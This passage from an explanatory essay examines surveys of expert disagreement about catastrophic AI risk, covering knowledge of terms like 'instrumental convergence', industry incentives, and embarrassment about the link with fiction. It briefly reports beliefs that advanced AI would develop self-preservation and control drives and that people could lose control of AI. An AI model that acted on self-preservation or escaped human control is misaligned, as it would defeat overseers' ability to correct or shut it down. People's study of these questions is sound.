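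The answers fell roughly into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and the other as an agent that they may not be able to control. People in the first cluster tended to know less about AI safety. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

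Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on. His results are less striking, with 21% knowing the term well or fairly well and 63% either never having heard of it or having only heard of it. Many apparently had the idea without the term, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

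Knowledge and worry were also only modestly related. Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried read more about AI safety. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so each side could point to gaps in the other's knowledge.

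Field also gave participants one of four texts to read. Three were warnings, including a vivid one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI. None had a clear effect on opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the collaboration spent weeks reading, and their estimate of the risk moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. JASON had heard Stuart Russell speak before it called the warnings uninformed. Unfamiliarity explains little about people who have thought about rogue AI and still disagree, though it may explain why others haven't thought about it.

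### Interests and embarrassment

Each side can point to the other's incentives. Companies and defence departments that want to adopt AI quickly have a reason to play the danger down, while safety organisations need donors to take it seriously. According to Cybersecurity Dive, practitioners in the security survey worried that the US government depends so heavily on AI companies' expertise that the industry could end up steering its own regulators. Their worry doesn't show whether an employer's interests affected their own estimates.

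In Field's survey, people in industry gave an average of 3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. One would expect this order if interests influenced the answers, but academics, who have less of a commercial stake, were much closer to industry than to safety researchers. People in industry were also the least likely to agree that safety work wastes time. The averages seem to come from only 14 people in industry and seven safety researchers, so a couple of different answers could have changed the results.

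Much of the research also comes from people and organizations with a stake in the question. Open Philanthropy funded the collaboration and helped choose its concerned participants, the Future of Life Institute supported the security survey, and Field worked on an AI safety fellowship. A reader of the collaboration suggested that AI safety researchers also have a personal motive, since they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by changing a forecast.

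He may be right about the motive, but that doesn't make the researchers wrong. Self-interest is also too flexible an explanation, since critics accuse AI companies both of hiding the danger to avoid regulation and of exaggerating it to advertise their products. Nor does it explain the superforecasters' estimates well, which were the lowest even though the forecasters had little obvious stake in the answer.

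Embarrassment about the link with fiction shows in how people have responded to the threat. Disarmament organisations turned down the campaign against autonomous weapons because they feared ridicule, and McCallum said he wasn't predicting a Hollywood scenario. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one of Field's respondents described an AI that becomes conscious and tries to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field suspected that cartoonish versions of the argument put experts off the technical one.

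If embarrassment matters, people should be more willing to report a high risk in private. The practitioners answered in confidence, and half of them put the chance of losing control at 33% or higher, which no agency has said in public. But agencies have to defend their published judgements with evidence and respondents don't, so caution alone could explain the difference. Embarrassment also can't explain why the collaboration's sceptics gave a median of only 0.12%, since the researchers identified them only by aliases.

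The security survey's data might allow a small test of whether practitioners are reluctant to sound alarmed in front of a colleague. They may be if the 16 people who answered in an interview gave lower estimates than similar people who filled in the form alone, but 16 people are too few to reveal anything but a large difference.
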